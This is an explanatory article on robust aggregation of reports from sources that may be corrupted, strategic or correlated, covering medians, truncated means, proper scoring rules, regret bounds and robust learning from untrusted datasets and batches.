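# Manipulation-robust learning from multiple information sources

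## The problem of combining reports that may be false, self-serving or copied

Manipulation-robust learning from multiple information sources is the study of how to form one belief from several reports when some may be false, slanted or copied from one another. A patient with three medical opinions faces this problem, as does a central bank with a panel of forecasters or a website that turns thousands of ratings into one star score. Statisticians, economists, decision theorists and computer scientists have worked on it under different names.

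Combining many reports can give a better estimate than a typical report does. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published the guesses that some 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair had made of the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the average visitor was much further off. But the visitors had no obvious reason to want the answer high or low. The median can be less reliable when some people do have such a reason, or when half of them have copied the same neighbour.

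### States, signals, reports and rules

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) begins with a weekend plan in Tel Aviv. Three reputable weather services put the chance of rain on Friday at 77%, 60% and 90%, and someone reading all three has to decide what to believe.

Their model has become standard. There is an unknown *state* (it rains or it does not). Each *source*, also called an expert, sender, agent or rater, observes a private signal about the state and supplies a *report*. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns all the reports into one estimate, probability or decision, and a *loss* measures how far that output is from the truth. The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution of the state and everything the sources observe. It determines how good each source is and how much their evidence overlaps, and whoever combines the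 reports usually does not know it. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) assumes the aggregator also does not know how likely rain was before anyone looked at the sky, or how far even perfect knowledge of the weather pattern would settle whether it rains.

In the basic model the sources are honest and differ only in what they have seen. Reports can mislead in three further ways, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

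### Corruption

A *corrupted source* is one that may report anything, including whatever does the most damage. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, give the example of five judges scoring an athlete, some of whom may have taken a bribe to push the score up or down. The adversaries in their model know the true state, see the honest reports and collude. Few real cheats can do all of this, but the model is deliberately pessimistic because a rule that works against such adversaries also works when the bad reports come from a broken sensor or a careless clerk.

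Suppose the scale ends at 10 and one of five judges switches to a 10.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6, 7.8 (all honest) | 7.40 | 7.4 |
| 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6, **10** (highest judge corrupted) | 7.84 | 7.4 |
| 7.0, 7.2, **10**, 7.6, 7.8 (middle judge corrupted) | 7.92 | 7.6 |

If one of five judges is corrupted, the mean score moves by a fifth of whatever that judge adds, so on a scale with no upper limit one judge could move it arbitrarily far. The median either stays the same or moves to the next honest score. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the five judges to push it outside the range of honest scores. More generally, as *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) sets out, one bad value can move a mean arbitrarily far, while it takes $(n+1)/2$ bad values to do the same to the median of an odd number $n$ of values. No sensible estimator of a centre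 remains reliable when more than half its data are corrupted.

Using the median to guard against a lone liar can also discard the report of a lone informed source, because the two can look exactly alike from the numbers alone. If four judges were looking away and only the fifth saw the athlete stumble, taking the median would discard the only score that carried any information.

### Strategy

A *strategic source* reports whatever best serves its own goal, given the rule for combining reports. For example, three economists forecast next year's growth, and a ministry will use the average. Two of them believe growth will be 2%, and the third believes 3%. If all are honest, the average is 2.33%. If the third reports 5% instead, the average becomes 3%, the figure she believes. Dietrich and List describe the general case, in which a panel member who finds the others' estimates too low reports more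 than she believes. She may sincerely think that her colleagues are wrong and that she is helping.

Her colleagues can do the same. Suppose the ministry accepts only figures from 0% to 10%, and each economist wants the average to be as close as possible to his or her own belief. The two cautious economists respond by lowering their figures, the third raises hers again, and the only equilibrium is reports of 0%, 0% and 9%. The average is then 3%, which is the dissenter's view, but nobody believes any of the three reported figures.

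A strategic source, unlike a corrupted one, adjusts its report to the rule used to combine reports, so the designer can influence what it reports by choosing the rule. If the ministry had announced that it would use the median, the third economist could not have moved the result from 2% whatever she reported, so she would have had nothing to gain by exaggerating. In this sense, the median is a *non-manipulable* rule.

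### Correlation

The third failure can occur even when no source lies or schemes. *Correlated sources* have errors or evidence that overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Measuring how much weaker requires Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the odds form as prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

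Suppose two sources answer a yes-or-no question with prior odds of 1 to 1. Each source is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and both say yes. The first report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds of yes to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. How much the second report changes the odds depends on where it came from.

If the second source made its own observation, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first source's, its report multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

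If the second source copied the first, it would repeat the first source's yes whether or not that answer was true. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 0.80.

Multiplying is justified when the observations are independent *given the hypothesis*, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states explicitly. Once the true answer is fixed, learning one observation must not change the probability of the other. Ten independent yeses would give odds of more than a million to one, while ten copies of the same yes would still give only 4 to 1. For the three Tel Aviv forecasts, an even prior and independent evidence would justify a 98% chance of rain, which is higher than every single forecast and well above their plain average of 76%.

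In the two-source example, the reader sees the same two yeses whether the sources are independent or one copied the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports and the sources' accuracy can be right in both cases. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.87, which is off by 0.07 either way. A long record might tell the two cases apart, because over many questions independent sources of this quality would agree only 68% of the time, while perfect copies would always agree.

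Most real sources are partly dependent on one another. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A footnote in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which two different newspapers work from the same wire report. Their agreement is stronger evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker than agreement between two reporters at the scene. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) describes sources that make similar mistakes because they use similar methods, even though they don't copy each other.

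For numerical estimates there is a neat formula. If $k$ sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten sources are worth 1.8 and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Bara shows that the formula is exact in that model and warns against carrying it over to others.

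Correcting for repeated reports can also go too far. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) considers a source that issues three agreeing reports, each 65% reliable. Together they provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent reports when the correlation between their correctness is 0.3, and as much as 1.27 when it is 0.6. The popular advice to count each source once is therefore correct only when the reports are perfect copies, and otherwise discards evidence.

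Correlated reports also weaken the median's protection against corrupted ones. If three of five judges have copied a mistaken colleague's score, the median is the mistaken score. An attacker can arrange this by running several false identities, which computer scientists call *sybils*.

### Scoring a forecast

Comparing rules requires a loss, and a badly chosen loss gives sources another reason to lie. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that in 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". He chose squared loss, under which a forecaster who reports probability $p$ loses $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not.

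Suppose she really believes the probability is $b$. Her expected loss is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on what she reports. The first is zero when $p = b$ and positive otherwise, so honesty is her best policy and her only best one. With a belief of 0.8 she expects to lose 0.16 if she reports 0.8, and 0.20 if she rounds up to certainty. A *proper scoring rule* is any loss that a source minimises in expectation by reporting its true belief; it is *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the sign, so that a high score is good.)

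Some natural-looking loss functions encourage dishonest reports. Under absolute loss, which is the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 by reporting 1. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not minimizes their expected loss by reporting 1.

Properness makes honest reporting optimal only for sources that care solely about their score. The economist wanted to move the ministry's average, not to score well. Forecasters may also gain by misreporting when a learner rewards accuracy with influence, because their influence depends on their weight relative to that of the others. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this happens even under squared loss.

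### Two meanings of regret

When nobody knows the information structure, an aggregation rule's worst-case loss is a poor guide to how good the rule is. Guo and Kong observe that the worst case is one where the sources know nothing, and every rule does badly in that case. Theorists therefore compare the rule with someone who faces the same difficulty but knows more.

*Regret against an informed benchmark* is the rule's expected loss minus that of an ideal aggregator who knows the information structure. The usual aim is to keep regret small for every structure in some class. Arieli and colleagues prove that, with squared loss and honest sources, regret equals the average squared distance between the rule's forecast and the ideal one, so it is easy to calculate in the two-source example. If the sources are either independent or perfect copies, the rule must specify in advance one forecast for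 when both say yes, its mirror image for when both say no, and 0.5 for when they disagree.

- Answering 16/17 costs nothing if the sources are independent and 0.020 if they are copies.
- Answering 0.80 costs nothing if they are copies and 0.014 if they are independent.
- Answering 0.864 costs 0.004 in either case, and no other answer has a lower worst case.

The third answer is never exactly right. It is what a cautious person would choose who cannot find out which case she is in.

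*Regret against the best source* belongs to a different setting, where a learner makes many forecasts in a row and sees each outcome. It is her total loss minus the total loss of the single source that did best in hindsight. For $T$ rounds, with $\ell_t$ the learner's loss in round $t$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ that of source $i$, Freeman and colleagues write it as

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}\right].$$

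If a learner loses 15 in total over 100 rounds and the best source loses 12, the learner's regret is 3, or 0.03 per round. Computer scientists say a method has *no regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The two guarantees are easy to confuse, but doing as well as the best source is often a much weaker requirement than doing as well as an ideal aggregator. Suppose the two independent sources from the earlier example, each right 80% of the time, honestly report 0.8 or 0.2 every round. Each loses 0.16 per round on average. A learner who repeats the first source has no regret against the best source in the long run, but an ideal aggregator who combines the two would lose only about 0.118. If every source repeats the same falsehood, a learner can match the best of them perfectly and still be badly wrong. But a guarantee relative to the best source can hold without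 any assumption about how signals arise. Freeman and colleagues allow both the beliefs and the outcomes to be arbitrary, even adversarial.

### What theorems, experiments and working systems can show

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It guarantees nothing about other cases, and its assumptions can be hard to meet. Dietrich and List prove that if the members of a group are competent and judge independently, their median judgment becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. They call these assumptions "very unrealistic", because people talk to each other and read the same evidence, and go on to prove a weaker result.

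Experiments show what people or machines do with a set of reports. The experimenter constructs the cases, so she knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time. Shao and colleagues gave language models 2,976 artificial cases, each with a known correct probability. When the reports were independent, telling the models to count each source once moved two of them further from the correct answer, although both followed the instruction almost exactly. Without the correct answer for comparison, this would have looked like success. But the prompts also included how reliable and how dependent the reports were, which hardly anyone knows outside a laboratory.

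Unlike either of these, working systems face opponents with something to gain and plenty of time. Freeman and colleagues mention the website FiveThirtyEight, which publicly scored pollsters and gave those with better scores more influence on its election forecasts, and they expect forecasters to respond to such incentives. Finding out whether they do, and how, requires records from working systems. These records are biased because they include only the manipulators who were caught, and they seldom show what the answer would have been without them.

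## Worst-case theorems on corrupted sources

The simplest measure of how well a rule withstands corrupted sources is its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of reports an attacker must control to push the result as far as he likes. This share is only $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ reports but about one half for the median, as the example of the five judges illustrated.

The *k-truncated mean* lies between the two. It discards the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest. Sports judges use cuts of this kind, and so did the administrators of LIBOR, the London interest-rate benchmark. An attacker who controls at most $k$ reports cannot push the result outside the range of the honest ones. Suppose one of his reports survives the cut. The $k$ discarded from the top are at least as high, so together with his own there are $k+1$ reports at or above that value. He controls at most $k$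 of them, so at least one is honest. The same argument works from below, so every report in the average lies between two honest ones. An attacker with $k+1$ reports can set them all to the same extreme value, and one survives the cut.

The breakdown point only marks the level of corruption at which damage becomes unlimited. An attacker who stays below it can still move the result within the range of honest reports, which may be enough for his purposes if honest sources disagree widely.

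### Why half is the limit

No rule can limit the error when half the sources are corrupted. Suppose a tank holds ten thermometers, five reading 20 degrees and five reading 30. The tank could be at 20 degrees with an attacker having changed the second five readings, or at 30 degrees with the attacker having changed the first five. The readings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the readings gives the same answer, which is wrong by at least 5 degrees in one of them. If the two groups were 2,000 degrees apart, that error would be at least 1,000 degrees. Adding thermometers doesn't help if the attacker still controls half of them, and choosing between the groups at random only spreads the error over both cases.

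Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, make the same point about data in general. If the false half of the data has the same shape as the real half but sits somewhere else, one can't tell from the data alone which half is real. They find that such symmetries are, to a large extent, the only real obstacle, and that two weaker aims are achievable even when most of the data are false.

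In *list-decodable learning* the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is nearly right. For the thermometers the list would be 20 and 30. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is honest, a list of about $1/\alpha$ answers is natural, because the data can contain at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. An attacker can bias the answer only a little with false data that resemble the honest data. False data that would bias it more look different, so they form a separate cluster. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that one answer on the list is within roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the truth, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data. If a tenth of the data is honest, that distance is about $3\sigma$.

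*Semi-verified learning* uses a few checked data points to choose from the list. In the tank example, one trusted thermometer would be enough. Choosing among $m$ candidates generally takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points. Conversely, if a problem can be solved with $j$ verified points, a learner with none can repeatedly draw $j$ points at random from the untrusted data and make a list of the results. All $j$ points are clean with probability $\alpha^j$, so about $(1/\alpha)^j$ draws will probably include a clean set.

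Three times the spread is a coarse answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can buy accuracy. For data with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1 in every direction, a list that contains the mean to within a distance $r$ needs about

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{r^2}\right)$$

entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and no algorithm can manage with fewer. The number of dimensions does not matter. If the constant were 1, a quarter of the data were honest and $r$ were 0.5, the list would have about 2,200 entries. Nobody wants to read such a list, but on the same rough reckoning some 31 trusted points would be enough to choose from it. Estimating a mean in 1,000 dimensions that accurately from trusted data alone would take about 4,000. The catch is that their efficient algorithm needs an amount of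 untrusted data that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this is a result about what is possible and not yet a practical method.

### The best rule for yes-or-no reports

When fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, many rules keep the damage finite. Guo and Kong find the best rule for a simple case. The state $\omega$ is either yes (1) or no (0), with prior probability $\mu$ of yes, and each of $n$ sources reports yes or no. An honest source reports yes with probability $a$ when the state is yes and with probability $b$ when it is no. Honest sources are thus equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. Attackers control $k$ of the sources, a share $\gamma = k/n$.

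The designer chooses a rule $f$ that turns $x$, the number of yeses, into a forecast between 0 and 1. Nature then chooses the worst pattern of correlation $\theta$ and the worst attack $\sigma$. The designer's aim is to minimise

$$\sup_{\theta,\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),\omega)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathrm{opt}_\theta(x_T),\omega)\big]\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $x_T$ the number of yeses from honest sources alone. The ideal aggregator $\mathrm{opt}_\theta$ knows the pattern of correlation and sees only the honest reports. This is regret against an informed benchmark, with a benchmark that never suffers the attack.

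Under absolute loss, the $k$-truncated mean is optimal as long as the corrupted share is not too large. For yes-or-no reports it takes the form

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le k\\[2pt] \dfrac{x-k}{n-2k} & k<x<n-k\\[2pt] 1 & x\ge n-k.\end{cases}$$

With ten sources, two of them corrupted, the rule is $(x-2)/6$, limited to the range 0 to 1. The last column below is for squared loss and assumes an even prior and honest sources that are right 80% of the time.

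| Yeses out of ten | Mean | Truncated mean | Best rule for squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Truncation protects a panel that nearly agrees, but it leaves a divided panel more exposed than plain averaging would. If all eight honest sources say no and the two attackers say yes, the truncated mean stays at 0 while the mean rises to 0.2. If the honest sources split four to four, the attackers can make the total either 4 or 6, which moves the mean between 0.40 and 0.60 and the truncated mean between 0.33 and 0.67. The truncated mean moves further because each report in the middle of the range counts for a sixth instead of a tenth.

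The worst case explains why such a rule is optimal. In the example with 80% sources, suppose that when the truth is yes, all eight honest sources say yes with probability 0.73, and only two do with probability 0.27. When the truth is no, none of them says yes with probability 0.73, and six do with probability 0.27. Each honest source is still right 80% of the time. The attackers always lie, so the total number of yeses is either 8 or 2, whatever the truth. Someone who saw only the honest reports would never be wrong, because 8 or 2 honest yeses mean yes, and 6 or 0 mean no. But when the designer sees a total of 8, the truth is yes only 73% of the time. She can do no better than follow the majority, which is wrong 27% of the time.

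The general formula for the regret is easier to read after a little rearrangement:

$$R=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\,e,\qquad e=\mu(1-a)+(1-\mu)b.$$

Here $e$ is the error rate of one honest source. Without attackers, the regret is $e$, so when the honest sources may be correlated in unknown ways, averaging them guarantees no more than picking one at random. Attackers multiply the regret by a factor that grows slowly at first and then quickly.

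| Corrupted sources out of ten | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | no closed formula |
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.228 |
| (ignoring all reports) | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The total number of sources does not appear in the formula. A thousand sources with 200 attackers are no safer than ten with two, because the honest sources can err together.

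The theorem's limit on the corrupted share depends on how accurate the honest sources are. With an even prior and the same error rate $e$ in both directions, the conditions reduce to $\gamma \le (1-2e)/(2-2e)$. The limit is close to one half when honest sources are nearly perfect, 37.5% when they are right 80% of the time, and one sixth when they are right 60% of the time. At the limit, regret reaches 0.5, which the designer could also get by ignoring every source. Beyond it, the optimal rule ignores them all and gives a constant answer.

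The truncated mean also requires the designer to know $k$, which she hardly ever will. In the running example, with two attackers, discarding two reports from each end gives a regret of 0.267. Discarding one gives 0.325, discarding three gives 0.32, and the plain mean gives 0.36. Guo and Kong conclude that regret grows about linearly with the error in $k$, which fits these figures. (The formula they print for this case must have a sign reversed, since it would give the plain mean a negative regret here.)

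Squared loss penalizes confident mistakes more, so the best rule gives less extreme answers. When there are eight yeses out of ten, the correct answer is yes 73% of the time in the worst case, so the rule answers 0.73. It gives the same answer for nine or ten yeses, answers 0.27 for two or fewer, and follows a straight line in between. This rule requires the values of $\mu$, $a$ and $b$. A designer who knows none of them can do no better than always answering 0.5, and one who knows only $\mu$ should always answer $\mu$. The truncated mean can be computed without any of the three, but checking that the corrupted share is within the limit requires them.

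If the designer must choose an answer instead of giving a probability, the best rule is to discard $k$ reports for each answer and follow one of the remaining reports at random. This rule also works for more than two answers if the corrupted share is small enough. For example, if 10 sources report low, 5 report medium and 2 report high, and three may be corrupted ($k = 3$), then 7 reports of low, 2 of medium and none of high remain, so the designer chooses low with probability 7/9.

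Guo and Kong tested these rules on image classifiers. They trained 100 models, each on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, to recognize one class of picture, such as cats. They then added corrupted models that either always voted against the honest majority or voted at random. When the corrupted models always opposed the majority, the squared-loss rule did best, a majority vote came close to the optimal rule, and the plain average deteriorated quickly as the number of corrupted models grew. With a few random voters, the plain average did better than the optimal rule, which was too conservative. The honest models were each right between 85% and 90% of the time, so their majority was seldom wrong, and nothing like the theorem's worst-case correlation arose. On this evidence, a majority vote, which needs no estimate of $k$, is good enough when the honest sources are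 accurate and mostly agree.

The results so far assume that sources are equally good and can give only two possible reports. Guo and Kong prove that the protection is lost if sources report probabilities and some may know far more than others. Suppose one source knows the answer and reports 100%, the other honest sources know nothing and report 50%, and a single attacker reports 0%. If the opposite answer is true, the informed source reports 0% and the attacker reports 100%. The set of reports is the same in both cases, so no rule can tell them apart, as with the tank of thermometers, except that one attacker among any number of sources is now enough. The best rule is to answer 50% and learn nothing. With $m$ possible answers, $m-1$ attackers have the same effect.

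They also show that a problem's vulnerability depends on $S$, the most that changing $k$ honest reports could move the ideal aggregator's answer. Under squared loss, the best achievable regret is at most $S^2$, and it is at least $pS^2/4$ if every set of honest reports that can occur has probability at least $p$. So if one panel member's report could rightly change the answer a lot, a single liar can also make the answer badly wrong. For example, when only one athletics judge saw a stumble, no way of combining scores can both give her score proper weight and be safe from a bribed colleague.

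### Sources that supply whole datasets

A source that supplies thousands of examples gives the designer much more to check than one that supplies a single yes or no. Lampert (2023), in *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, points out that learning from several sources is no easier than learning from one, but manipulation is harder because the adversary has to respect the boundaries between sources.

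The comparison case is a single dataset in which an attacker controls a share $\gamma$ of the examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, however much data there is. For example, suppose two candidate rules for a spam filter differ only on mail from one sender, who accounts for a ninth of all mail. The attacker replaces 10% of the training examples with wrongly labelled mail from this sender. Honest examples from the sender make up a ninth of the remaining 90%, which is also 10% of the total. The data now contain as many "spam" labels as "not spam" labels for that sender, and would look the same whichever rule were true. Whichever rule the learner picks, it will misjudge all of the sender's mail if the other is true, an error of one ninth, or 0.1/0.9. If the attacker can inspect the data before choosing which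 examples to replace, the lower bound rises to $2\gamma$.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study $N$ sources with $m$ examples each, where an attacker controls a share $\gamma$ of the sources. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual standard of success in learning theory.) If $\gamma$ is below one half, and the honest sources all draw from the same distribution, the learner's error approaches that of the best available rule as $m$ grows. For common kinds of learning problem, the excess error is at most of the order

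$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)Nm}}+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is what a learner would achieve who knew which sources were honest and pooled their data. The second is the price of not knowing.

The method that achieves this is simple to describe.

1. For every pair of sources, find the candidate rule whose error rate differs most between the two datasets. The size of that difference is the distance between the sources.
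2. Trust a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
3. Pool the trusted datasets and train on them as usual.

Honest datasets drawn from the same distribution become more alike as they grow, so the learner will keep the honest majority. It may also keep a corrupted source, but only if that source is close to at least one honest source. Every candidate rule then has nearly the same error rate on the corrupted data as on honest data, so the corrupted source can do little harm. When there are two labels, Lampert's practical way to measure the distance is to flip all the labels in one dataset, merge it with the other, and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier does well, the datasets are far apart. The learner does not need to know $\gamma$, and it loses almost nothing if no source is corrupted.

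Pooling the data from all sources fails, even if the learner then applies a robust method to the pool. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any such learner there is a case where the error exceeds $\gamma/(8(1-\gamma))$ with probability above 1/20, however much data there is. For $\gamma = 0.1$ this bound is about 1.4%. The attacker is no stronger than before and still controls only certain sources, but the learner has discarded the record of which source each example came from.

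Adding data to each source is not interchangeable with adding sources. The figures below use the bound with $\gamma = 0.1$ and all constants set to 1, so only their ratios are meaningful.

| Sources | Examples per source | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, known to be honest | 10,000 | 0.0100 | none | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
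| 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

According to the first two rows, an honest party has reason to share data even if a tenth of its partners are malicious. The last two rows have the same total number of examples, but the bound is almost four times lower when the examples come in large datasets. If each source supplied only one example, the division into sources would no longer constrain the attacker, and the problem would reduce to that of Kearns and Li. This limitation is not specific to the method of Konstantinov and colleagues, who prove that for any learner and any number of sources, there is a case where the excess error is above $\gamma/(8m)$ with probability greater than 1/20. This lower bound is much smaller than the $\gamma/\sqrt{m}$ in the upper bound, so the exact amount of error that corruption makes unavoidable is still unknown in general.

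Two conditions matter in practice. First, the bound above assumes that the attacker's sources are fixed in advance. If the attacker can look at all the data before choosing which sources to take over, the proven guarantee has $\gamma^{1/4}$ in place of $\gamma$, or 0.56 instead of 0.1 in the example, though Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove most of the difference. Second, honest sources have to be alike. A hospital with unusual patients may look like a corrupted source, and a filter that keeps only typical sources will drop it.

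### Estimating frequencies from untrusted batches

More precise results exist for a narrower task. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, imagine a phone company that wants to know which words people mean when they mistype. Each phone supplies a small batch of data, people's typing habits differ a little, and some users may get together to corrupt the suggestions for a prank. The aim is to estimate a list of probabilities, one for each possible word. They prove that no algorithm can, with probability greater than one half, get the error below

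$$2\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2k}},$$

even with infinitely many batches. In this formula:

- $\epsilon$ is the share of corrupted batches, which must be less than one half.
- $k$ is the number of observations in each batch (and no longer the number of corrupted sources).
- $\eta$ is the most by which an honest person's own distribution may differ from the target, measured in *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
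- The error is the sum of the absolute errors in all the estimated probabilities, known as the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation.

Suppose 10% of batches are corrupted, each batch has 50 observations, and honest people are identical, so $\eta = 0$. The error floor is $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$. To see why, suppose there are only two words, and compare a world where the first has probability 49.5% with one where it has 50.5%. Batches of 50 from the two worlds are so similar that an attacker who controls a tenth of the batches can give the complete collection exactly the same distribution in both worlds. The best compromise estimate is 50%, which is off by half a percentage point for each word, or 0.01 in total.

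Without the division into batches, the lower bound on the error would be ten times higher. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) shows why with an example. An attacker who controls 10% of single observations can make a word that nobody uses look like one with a probability of 10%, so an $L_1$ error of at least 0.1 is unavoidable in one of the two cases. Batches help because the average of $k$ honest observations varies only by about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A corrupted batch that strays much further than that can be detected, and one that stays within that range can shift the overall result by at most the range times the batch's share of the data.

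Qiao and Valiant's algorithms come within a constant factor of the floor but are too slow for practical use. One takes time exponential in the number of words, and its guarantee holds only if fewer than one batch in 900 is corrupted. Jain and Orlitsky found the first method that runs in polynomial time. For any group of words, the share of a batch that falls in the group should vary by a predictable amount between honest batches, so more variation than that indicates that some batches are corrupted. The algorithm finds a group with excess variation and deletes batches at random, favouring those whose share is far from the median, so that each deletion removes a corrupted batch with probability at least 0.95. It repeats this until the excess is gone. There are too many groups to check one by one, but an approximation method finds one with at least 56% of the largest excess.

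Jain and Orlitsky guarantee an $L_1$ error of at most $100\,\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)/k}$ for up to 40% of corrupted batches. The constant is so large that the guarantee is useless for small batches. In the example with 50 observations, the bound is 2.1, but the error can never exceed 2. To guarantee an error of 0.1 with a tenth of the batches corrupted, each batch would need about 23,000 observations. The method did much better in simulations. With 1,000 observations per batch and 200 words, it was nearly as accurate as an oracle that knew which batches were corrupted, and it remained accurate with 49% corrupted. They varied the attack and reported the worst result for each setting. The most damaging false batches were at an intermediate distance from the truth, because those farther away were easy to remove and those closer did no harm.

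Their error is still larger than the floor by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, roughly 1.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, give evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid this factor. They prove that statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, cannot do better in general with polynomial resources. Their own polynomial-time method has the same factor, and some versions also protect privacy by limiting how much the output can change when one person's whole batch changes. Privacy and robustness are related, since a result that hardly depends on any one person also gives a single attacker little influence.

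None of these algorithms can remove the $2\eta$, the part of the floor that comes from differences between honest people. If each batch has 5,000 observations, a tenth of the batches are corrupted, and honest people's habits differ from the target by up to 0.01, then the attack contributes 0.001 to the floor and the differences between honest people contribute 0.02. Larger batches reduce only the attack's contribution.

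## Theorems on honest sources with unknown correlation

A rule for combining reports can fail completely even when every source is honest. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and lights when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. One person sees only the upstairs switch, another sees only the downstairs switch, and neither sees the lamp. If asked how likely the lamp is to be on, both honestly answer 1/2, although anyone who saw both switches would know whether it was on.

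Arieli and colleagues use this *parity* structure to find the limit of what any rule can guarantee. The aggregator receives the same two reports whether the lamp is on or off, so she has to give the same forecast $c$ in both cases. Her expected squared loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12c^2=\tfrac14+\left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

and the ideal aggregator's is zero, so her regret is at least 1/4. She could have guaranteed that by answering 1/2 without listening to anyone. If the information structure may be anything at all, no rule beats ignoring the sources.

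Arieli and colleagues show that the problem remains under a fairer benchmark, where the ideal aggregator sees only the reports, as the real one does, and not the switches. A slight change to the probabilities makes each report fall just above or just below 1/2, which reveals the position of the switch. Suppose there are two kinds of wiring. In one, matching reports mean that the lamp is on, and in the other they mean that it is off. Someone who knows the wiring can work out the answer from the reports alone, but someone who doesn't can still do hardly better than 1/2. Babichenko and Garber (2018) point out in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* that past outcomes don't help in the original example either.

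### Independent sources and the missing prior

The two switches tell you nothing separately and everything together. The usual way to exclude such cases is to assume that the sources' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. Let $O=\mu/(1-\mu)$ be the prior odds. A source whose evidence has likelihood ratio $L_i$ honestly reports a probability $x_i$ with odds $x_i/(1-x_i)=O\,L_i$. All the evidence together gives odds of $O\,L_1L_2$. Replacing each $L_i$ by the reported odds divided by $O$ gives

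$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{1}{O}\cdot\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\cdot\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}.$$

Each report already includes the prior, so multiplying two reports counts the prior twice. Dividing by $O$ removes the extra copy. With $n$ sources, the divisor is $O^{\,n-1}$.

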